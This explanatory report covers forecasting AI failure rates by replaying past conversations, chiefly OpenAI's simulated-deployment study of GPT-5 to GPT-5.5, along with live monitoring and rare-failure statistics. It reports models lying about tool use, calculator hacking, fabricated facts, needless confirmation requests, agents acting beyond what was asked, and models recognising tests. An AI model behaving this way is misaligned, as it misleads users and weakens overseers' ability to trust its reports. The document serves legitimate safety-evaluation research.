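# Simulating an AI system before release and monitoring it afterwards for what the simulation missed

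## What simulation and live monitoring each measure

In a deployment simulation, the developer tests a new AI system before release by running it on records of how people used an earlier one. The developer counts the failures and uses their frequency to forecast how often they will occur after release. Live monitoring measures the system once people are using it. Developers have reason to do both, because a forecast based on past use can be accurate about everyday failures and still miss those that are very rare or that arise only under conditions that haven't occurred yet. Live monitoring can catch some of these, though a failure may already have affected someone by then.

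The fullest published test of such forecasts concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They cut a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages, discard the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. The part of the conversation they keep is called the prefix. A grader, which is a model or other procedure, then labels whether each new reply shows a given failure. The share of replies that do is the forecast rate, usually given per 100,000 replies. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real replies to get the realised rate.

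### Other ways of testing a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers measure and compare systems. Its designers often mean the tasks to represent real use, but the mix they choose seldom matches what users send. Developers therefore cannot convert a score of 92% into a number of failures per 100,000 replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, adds that models increasingly detect that some tasks are tests and behave differently on them than in use.

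In red-teaming, people or automated systems deliberately try to make an AI system fail. Unlike a benchmark, red teams can adapt their attacks to the system, so they are better at finding its worst behaviour. Their findings show that a failure is possible but not how often it will occur, because the attackers chose inputs that might cause trouble. Finding no failures doesn't prove much either, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that risks are not necessarily low just because none were identified. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post in which OpenAI announced its method, describes adversarial tests as the better tool for rare and severe failures, and simulation as a way to estimate how often more common ones will occur.

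Some simulations use invented users instead of records. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the digital bank Nubank, where language models play the customers of a support chatbot and other software simulates the responses of the bank's internal tools. Because the synthetic customers can react to what the chatbot writes, a conversation can continue for several turns, which is impossible when a recorded conversation stops at a fixed prefix. But the customers are only as realistic as the model that plays them. Alcobaça and colleagues therefore require the simulation only to show whether a candidate is better or worse than the current version by enough to matter, not to match live figures exactly.

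In shadow running, the new system receives a copy of each live request and the developer stores its outputs, while users still get answers from the old system. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this stage after an offline check on a fixed set of prompts, because live traffic has real loads and request lengths that the fixed set does not test. The main advantage over replaying records is that shadow traffic includes new topics as soon as users ask about them.

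But neither method lets anyone respond to the new system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shadow running as passive because the new controller only logs what it would have done while the old one acts. This is a serious limitation in driving. If the new software had braked, the car behind would have slowed too, and the sensors would have recorded different data from then on. A single chatbot reply is easier to judge before the user has answered it.

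In a staged release, the new system's outputs reach users for the first time, starting with a small share of them. Engineers call this first stage a canary release. If the results are acceptable, the developer enlarges the share. Otherwise, the developer restores the old version. Many developers also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the outcomes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the inputs may be changing during the comparison. Random assignment keeps the comparison valid because such a change affects both groups alike, but this week's result may not hold for next month's users.

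Staged release gives the most direct evidence, but its failures affect real users. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, a 2026 paper on software development, cites an interview study whose title sums up the practitioners' case for releasing in stages: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". A forecast from past records is an attempt to learn something about that behavior before release.

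### When the inputs or the right answers change

Any forecast from records assumes that live use will resemble them. Differences between the two are called distribution shift, which takes two main forms.

In one form of distribution shift, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation of correct outputs to inputs, P(Y|X), does not. For example, a chatbot receives more homework questions when the school term starts than it did in August, but the right answer to each question stays the same. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, gives medical examples, such as a clinic that installs different imaging equipment or has different lighting.

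In the other form, the right answer to the same input changes. For example, a price rise changes the right answer to "What does it cost to post a letter?" Here P(Y|X) changes, and P(X) may stay the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this concept drift and describes it as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a model of this type has learned to estimate. *CaDrift* (2026) instead uses "concept drift" as the umbrella term and "distributional shift" only for changes in the right answer. The broader sense of distribution shift is more useful for judging forecasts, since either form can make a forecast wrong.

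A change in inputs alone can raise a system's overall failure rate. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's traffic is medical questions, and it fails 100 times per 100,000 replies on those and 10 times per 100,000 on everything else. The overall rate is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10, or 10.9 per 100,000. If medical questions rise to 10% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 19 per 100,000, even though the failure rate for each kind of question has not changed.

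Developers also detect the two forms in different ways. They can notice a surge of medical questions by looking at the inputs, without grading any replies. The day after the postage price rises, the inputs look the same as before, so only a person or system that knows the new price can detect the error.

The pace of a shift also matters. Conditions may change abruptly or in small steps, or the old and new conditions may coexist for a time. *CaDrift* notes that some shifts recur every year with the seasons. Records that cover a full year will therefore contain conditions missing from a single summer's records.

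### Three expressions of uncertainty

Discussions of AI reliability often run together three different quantities, all of which may appear as a percentage or a range.

A confidence interval for a rate shows how precisely a sample estimates it. If a grader finds 20 failures in 100,000 simulated replies, the estimate is 20 per 100,000 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 31. If the developer drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Larger samples narrow the interval. For example, 2,000 failures in ten million replies give the same estimate, but the interval is roughly 19.1 to 20.9. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples. If the grader mislabels replies, or the simulated environment differs from the real one (which causes what this report calls fidelity error), the true rate can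 lie well outside a very narrow interval.

A prediction interval is a range for a single new case. For example, software in a car might predict that a pedestrian will be between two and four metres from the kerb in two seconds, using a method whose ranges contain the actual position in 90% of cases. More data will improve the range but never reduce it to a single position, because pedestrians differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the next reply will be a failure, the prediction is a set of possible answers instead of a range, and the set contains both answers when the outcome is uncertain. Knowing that a model fails 20 times in 100,000 replies gives almost no help in predicting which replies will fail.

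A chatbot may write that it is 90% sure of an answer, or a classifier may attach a probability of 0.9 to one. This stated confidence is an output of the system under test, so it can be wrong like any other output. To check it, engineers have to collect many answers given with 90% confidence and count how many were correct. If about nine in ten were, the model is well calibrated on inputs of that kind. They can also use stated confidence to build a prediction interval, but they need cases with known outcomes to set its width.

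Distribution shift can make confidence intervals, prediction intervals and calibration unreliable. A confidence interval computed from June's records applies only to June's rate. A prediction interval with 90% coverage in one city may have much lower coverage in another. A model can be well calibrated on homework questions but badly overconfident on medical ones.

### Two kinds of novelty

Although a simulation reuses requests from old conversations, it can reveal new failures because the new model writes the answers. Suppose a new model tells users that it checked a source when it did not. Ordinary requests bring this out, and the records contain thousands of them. The old model answered them honestly, but the simulation replaces its answers with the new model's, including the false claims. OpenAI says of its own method that realistic contexts can draw out behaviour that was absent from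 the original traffic. Somebody still has to look for that behaviour, since a grader written for known failures will miss an unforeseen one. Williams and colleagues therefore run an automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour before they decide which failures to count.

Replaying recorded conversations cannot produce failures that depend on inputs or conditions absent from the records. For example, if the new model can place orders on a user's behalf and the old one could not, few recorded conversations will contain a request to place an order, and none will show how people phrase such requests once they know the feature exists. Replay also cannot produce failures that depend on world events that have not yet happened.

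Simulation can also miss failures because they are rare. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary conversations may well be missing from a sample of one million, though a larger sample would eventually include it. But sampling more old conversations won't reveal failures that arise only in situations none of those conversations contain.

An input is called out-of-distribution when it is unlike the reference data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines out-of-distribution failure relative to the model's training data, but for a forecast the relevant reference data are the records used to make it. Legal questions in Portuguese might appear in the training data but not in those records. The developer would then have no forecast for them, even if the model answers them well.

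### Live signals and the errors of monitors

Monitoring covers more than counting failures. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, define it as any measurement, potentially continuous, made after a system has gone into at least partial operation, which includes the early stages of a staged release. They distinguish six kinds of monitoring, ranging from security to effects on society. Functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system continues to work as intended, is the most natural kind to pair with a forecast.

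Live monitoring has one great advantage over any test that developers design beforehand. As Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put it, the test cases come from the running system itself, so nobody has to imagine them in advance. The drawback is that these cases arrive without correct answers attached. A monitor must therefore often work from surrogates, quantities that tend to move when performance does. Three live signals can supplement a forecast:

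- Widening uncertainty: the system's prediction intervals grow wider on live cases than they were on the records, which suggests that it is working where it is less reliable.
- Early departure from the forecast: the realised rate of a failure differs from the forecast rate by more than chance would explain.
- Unfamiliarity: a novelty detector, a procedure that scores how unlike the reference data an input or a behaviour is, gives unusually high scores.

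A monitor that raises alarms on such signals can raise a false alarm, when nothing relevant has changed. It can also detect a failure late or miss it entirely. The detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a failure and the alarm. For a given monitor and stream of data, lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

A monitor that checks for 20 types of failure once a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check, will produce about 73 false alarms a year. Staff who have to investigate every one will be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would let real failures run longer before anyone notices.

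Rare failures also take some minimum time to detect, whatever threshold is chosen. If a new failure occurs once per 100,000 replies, the first instance will appear, on average, after 100,000 replies. That takes about a quarter of an hour for a service that sends ten million replies a day, and more than three months for one that sends a thousand a day. A single instance is also seldom enough to distinguish a changed failure rate from bad luck.

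## How past records are turned into a forecast

Williams and colleagues turn old conversations into a forecast in four steps and check the forecast in a fifth step after release. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose conversations that resemble future use and to build a test environment that behaves like the live product.

### From an old conversation to a forecast rate

The developer first draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with every eligible message equally likely to be chosen. Each chosen message becomes the end of a prefix. Each kind of request is then about as common in the sample as in real use, so the developer can use the failure rate in the sample to estimate the rate in live traffic.

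For the main study, the researchers used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, enterprise accounts, requests from outside software and conversations with attached files. The forecast therefore doesn't estimate rates for the excluded uses, such as uploading a contract and asking for a summary. An automated process removed identifying details from the remaining conversations.

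Next, the unreleased model writes a reply to each prefix. Williams and colleagues write this as X → Y, where X is the model that replies and Y is the model whose past conversations supply the prefixes. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from users' conversations with GPT-5.2. For a failure of type c, r_c(X → Y) is the forecast rate, and r_c(X) is the actual rate once X is in use. The method works to the extent that the two rates are close.

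Each simulation stops after one reply, but some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may build up over many exchanges. Many prefixes already contain several exchanges, though the old model wrote the assistant's replies in them. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The third step is the automated audit for new kinds of misbehaviour. The developer adds any important new types to the list of known failures, then finalises a grader for each type on the list. In the study, each grader was a set of instructions to GPT-5 Thinking, which labelled only the last reply in each conversation. To detect dishonesty and similar misbehaviour, it also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model being graded writes before it answers. A false claim can look like an honest mistake until the grader finds that the model had identified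 it as false in that reasoning.

Choosing the graders before release and keeping them unchanged stops the developer from later redefining a failure to make the forecast look more accurate, but the graders can still be wrong. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can perfectly match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate.

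The fourth step is to calculate the forecast rate from K failures in N replies. The study uses (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N, a standard correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. The correction changes little when there are many failures. When there are none in 100,000 replies, it gives a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000 instead of zero, so the researchers can still calculate by what factor the forecast was off.

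The fifth step is to measure the actual failure rates after release. This shows whether the list lacked an important type of failure, whether the rate of each known failure changed in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast rates were.

All these rates describe what the model writes, which is not always what users see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model, notes that the company has safeguards besides the model's training. OpenAI therefore expected fewer violations in practice than the forecasts implied.

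### How close the forecasts came

The study covers the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering, of four successive releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They compared forecast and actual rates for the three later models, using prefixes from GPT-5 conversations for the earliest forecast.

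The graders tracked 20 types of failure. Eleven concern content or conduct that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. For GPT-5.4, actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies.

With rates so far apart, a difference of five per 100,000 may be trivial for one failure and large for another. The researchers therefore measure error as a factor, dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller. If the realised rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5×. OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5×. Across all 60 pairs of forecast and realised rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on a straight line.

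That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible guess will correlate with the outcome. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the realised rates, and using the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87. The median error is roughly 1.5× for both.

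Individual failures are more informative, because there the two guesses can differ widely. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2 realised rate | GPT-5.4 forecast rate | GPT-5.4 realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
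| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase no one could have foreseen from GPT-5.2's rate alone. For fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's rate predicted the new rate much better than the simulation did.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about a failure's exact rate than about whether it will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions of the direction of change with those from Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among failures whose actual rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation was correct in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation was wrong about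 sexual content in GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

The 13 cases come from all three releases and include only forbidden content, because the older test, which uses challenging prompts, does not cover dishonesty. Three of that test's six errors were ties. They concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so it could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, it was right in 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, it was right 9 times and the simulation 8 times.

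Direction is easier to predict than a rate partly because the researchers simulated the old model as well as the new one. For hate speech, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the realised rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the simulation correctly predicted an increase.

### Tests against simpler forecasts

The researchers registered their main hypotheses publicly before they looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes. One was that the simulation would be more accurate than simply assuming the previous model's rates. Another was that it would be more accurate than rates estimated from the challenging prompts. (A third concerned new kinds of misbehaviour.)

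The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome, so a lower score is better. If a forecast gives a failure probability p, and K of N live replies then show the failure, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. To compare two methods, they took the difference between the methods' scores for every type of failure and averaged the differences. To see whether chance could explain the average, they recalculated it for every possible combination of plus and minus signs on those differences.

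The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates on 11 of 20 types of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that about two thirds of the sign combinations would have favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did. A few types of failure determined the average. The gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

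Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to how little changed between the two models. When a rate stays about the same, the old rate is already an accurate forecast, and any bias in the simulation makes its forecast worse. The simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but for only 3 of the other 9. The explanation is reasonable, but a developer cannot sort failures this way before release, because the size of each change is what the forecast has to estimate.

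The comparison with challenging prompts went better, though it is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.047 implies. The older test does not produce rates, so the researchers fitted a line for each type of failure, relating the test's scores to the realised rates of only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation estimated 12.0 and the realised rate was 11.4, so even a much less accurate simulation would have done better than the older test.

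The researchers first registered forecasts on 6 March 2026. After GPT-5.4 was released, they made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had made the challenging-prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting these mistakes changed the results.

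| Version of the analysis | Better than previous rates | p-value | Better than challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so the paper warns against treating the final comparison with challenging prompts as confirmatory. The team did not fit the revised forecasts to the results, but it produced them with a pipeline that did not exist when GPT-5.4 was released. They therefore show what the improved method could have predicted rather than what OpenAI knew at the time.

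The forecasts in the system card, dated 5 March, informed the release. OpenAI forecast harassment at 46.6 per 100,000 replies. The April revision lowered this to 36.5, further from the actual rate of 63.4. The revision also lowered the forecast for violent wrongdoing from 22.9 to 15.9, which matched the actual rate. OpenAI said it used the figures to check for large regressions that would call for further investigation.

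### Calculator hacking

The study's greatest success and largest error both concern calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The researchers class this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. A user may believe that the model looked something up when it only did arithmetic.

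The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. No one had been tracking it, and OpenAI reports that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of the GPT-5.1 release and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour beforehand.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and they describe the result as limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They knew of no other significant new misalignment in these releases, so they had no second case to test the audit on.

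By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list and had its own grader. GPT-5.2 had shown it 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than 80%, to 1.7, for GPT-5.4. The rate rose to 35.2 instead, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 3.2.

On a service that sends ten million replies a day, the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 would mean 170 cases a day, while the actual rate of 35.2 would mean 3,520. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

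For an audit to find a failure, the simulation only needs to produce it often enough for someone to notice. Estimating the failure's rate accurately also requires the simulation to reproduce its triggers as often as they occur in live use.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast from past conversations can be wrong for two reasons even when the graders work well. One is distribution shift, which happens when users send the new model different requests from those they sent the old one. The other is fidelity error, such as a simulated web search that responds differently from the live one. They have different remedies, so it helps to know which error is larger.

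Williams and colleagues separate them with three rates for GPT-5.4:

- 5.4 → 5.2, the forecast itself, in which GPT-5.4 answers old prefixes in the simulated environment;
- 5.4 → 5.4, in which it answers prefixes from its own live conversations, still in the simulated environment;
- the realised rate in live use.

The 5.4 → 5.2 and 5.4 → 5.4 simulations use the same model and simulated environment but different prefixes, so any gap between their rates comes from the change in prefixes. The 5.4 → 5.4 rate and the realised rate come from the same model and the same source of conversations, so a gap between them points to the simulated environment.

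The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the realised rate is 30 per 100,000, the 5.4 → 5.4 rate is 10 and the forecast is 20. The environment makes the rate 3× too low, and the old prefixes double it, so the forecast is only 1.5× too low. That final error is smaller than either of its components, and a developer who saw only the final error might conclude that the simulation was sound.

In the study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any type of failure would have been about 2.5×. The environment was also the main source of the error for calculator hacking, which GPT-5.4 did much less often in simulation than in the live product, even when given the right conversations. If changing the prefixes moved no rate by more than about 2.5×, its simulated rate on its own prefixes cannot have been much above 4 per 100,000, compared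 with a live rate of 35.2.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users. They say they have since removed this difference. If they are right, the main cause is something engineers can fix, unlike changes in what people ask from month to month. However, the paper does not report a repeat of the GPT-5.4 forecast with the corrected pipeline.

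Old prefixes did less harm here partly because GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar, successive versions of one product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with a major new ability. They drew their prefixes from a long period to cover seasonal changes, but rates varied so much within a single deployment that they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

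A developer can fully separate the errors only after release, because doing so requires live conversations with the new model. But it can measure fidelity error beforehand on the model already in use, by replaying that model's own conversations and comparing the resulting rates with its live rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) includes such a check on GPT-5.4. The two sets of rates differed, and OpenAI called the pipeline "still experimental" and its biases sometimes significant. It also suspected that one step in preparing the records, removing personal details, was causing the grader to report fabricated facts where there were none.

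### Simulating the tools that agents use

Fidelity is hardest to achieve for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, such as inspecting and editing files, running programs and sending network requests. Each result depends on the state of the files and services at that moment, and it is often impossible to rebuild that state exactly. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems is not a safe alternative, because it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

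Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave it four resources:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same result as before, including any failure of a service;
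- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it can actually run commands;
- a database of past commands and the responses to them;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

The original conversation is less useful once the new model issues commands that the old model never issued, because the record contains no results for them.

The researchers tested realism on a sample drawn from about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four resources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

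The result depends on the judge as well as the simulator, because a more capable model, or an engineer who knows the code, might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A better sign that the simulation is realistic is that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

OpenAI then used the approach to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside the company. OpenAI expected it to be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several respects, such as treating existing work as its own or starting to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misalignment was of low severity. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. The paper gives no rates from GPT-5.5's actual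 use, so this forecast is still unchecked.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because its conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, to find out what an outside auditor could do. Its contributors received free access to the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

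Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate, with an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. But an auditor using them to predict which of two models would show a given failure less often would still have been right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Another limitation for auditors is that developers do not usually publish a model's chain of thought. When the graders judged misaligned behaviour without it, the average error for that behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. It is also unclear how well WildChat would work for other companies' models, because its contributors were using ChatGPT and people may make different requests of other products.

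### Whether models can tell that it is a simulation

Real conversations are also better than invented tests because they contain few signs of being a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to elicit deception.

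The conventional tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file with a particular name. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests were often similar. They came from students with homework and from people trying out what the model could do.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the chains of thought that GPT-5.2 wrote while replying. It reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 26.8% in the tests for scheming. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones.

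If the model suspects a test about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, it is less likely to have behaved unusually well in the simulation because it thought it was being tested. The simulation could still be inaccurate in other ways. For example, GPT-5.2 could mistake a simulated conversation for a real one even if the simulated browsing tool responded differently from the live one, and that difference would distort the forecast.

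### A contrast from driving

A chatbot simulation can stop after one reply because the forecast concerns only that reply. A collision usually results from a series of decisions and other road users' responses to them, so a driving simulator has to keep running after the first decision.

Log replay is the nearest equivalent to reusing a prefix. The simulator moves every other vehicle and pedestrian along its recorded path while the new software drives the car. This works as long as the car stays close to where it was in the recording. As in shadow running, nobody responds to the new software. If it brakes early, the recorded car behind may run into it, though a human driver would probably have avoided the collision.

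Developers can instead simulate road users that react, using models trained on recorded traffic. The car behind then slows down, but the forecast collision rate now depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. If they are more attentive than real drivers, they will avoid collisions that the new software's mistakes would cause on real roads, and the forecast will be too low.

Generative models can also create entire scenes, including what the car's cameras would see, for situations that no vehicle in the fleet has recorded. A developer can generate a thousand flooded roads and measure how often the software fails on them. To forecast failures per million miles, the developer also needs to know how often cars meet flooded roads, which can't be learned from the generated scenes.

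## Why past records cannot show every new failure

Even if a simulation reproduced the live product exactly, the developer could still miss new failures. Some are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, and replaying more conversations mainly helps to find these. Others depend on conditions that nobody has recorded, on what users do once they have the new system, or on long series of actions, which replaying a single reply does not reproduce. The simulation may also produce a failure that the audit does not detect.

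### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a developer replays n conversations and finds no failure of some type. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the developer sets this chance to 5%:

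(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failure appears in n cases, and statisticians call it the rule of three. After 100,000 replies without a failure, the bound is 3 per 100,000. On a service that sends ten million replies a day, a failure at that rate would occur 300 times a day.

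The same reasoning gives the chance that a rare failure appears at least once in the replays. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it in a million replays is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The developer would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it.

A sample with no failures also gives no way to tell one very low failure rate from another. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the failure rate in a sample will almost always be zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. At ten million replies a day, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ means a failure about every three years, while 10⁻²⁰ means practically none.

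Even when the sample includes a request that can cause a failure, the failure may rarely appear, because language models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. A deployment simulation draws only one reply per prefix, so a harmless reply does not rule out a harmful one from the same prefix.

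An audit for unknown failures usually needs several instances before anyone notices a pattern. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they registered their hypothesis that GPT-5.4's live conversations would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a detectable rate. They calculated that rate by assuming that there would be at most ten new types, and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type at or above that rate, split equally into 0.5% for each of the ten possible types.

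The threshold, θ, is therefore the rate at which a failure has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer in N conversations:

P(Binomial(N, θ) ≤ 9) = 0.005

When failures are rare and N is large, the probability of seeing a given number of failures depends almost entirely on the average number, Nθ. The chance of nine or fewer failures falls to 0.5% when that average is about 20. With about 700,000 conversations, θ is then 20/700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000 (1 in 35,000).

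The audit found no new type of failure in those conversations, but at ten million replies a day, a new failure could still occur 280 times a day. The 700,000 conversations came from live use after release, so a simulation of the same size could match the threshold only if it produced each failure as often as live use does.

In its post on the method, OpenAI gives a much lower limit, saying that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The post does not derive this figure, but the most likely explanation is sample size. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and a companion post by OpenAI says that its live rates are based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model. A failure that occurs 1 time in 200,000 will appear once, on average, in a sample of that size.

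The limit of one expected instance is enough for a very rough estimate of a known failure that already has a grader, though 37% of such samples would contain no instance. At the limit of 1 in 35,000, an unknown failure is almost certain to appear at least ten times. The table shows how these limits and the rule of three change with sample size, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Replies examined | Rate at which one instance is expected | 95% upper bound if none appears | Rate at which ten instances are 99.5% certain |
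|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 700,000 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 2.86 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

All these figures assume that the sample and live use contain the same mix of conversations.

### Conditions with no recorded case

If the mix of requests has changed but the records contain every kind, the developer can correct the forecast by reweighting. The developer multiplies the weight of each recorded request of kind x by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is that kind's share of the records and q(x) is its expected share after release. If medical questions rise from 1% to 10% of traffic, each recorded medical question counts ten times and every other request counts about 0.91 times. The developer still has to estimate the new shares, and large weights make the forecast less precise because a few requests then determine much of it.

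If a kind of request never appears in the records, p(x) is zero, the weight is undefined, and there is no case to count more heavily. Statisticians call this missing support. Suppose a chatbot gains the ability to read users' calendars. Records from before the change contain no replies based on a calendar, so a developer can't use them to find out how often the new model will reveal a private appointment.

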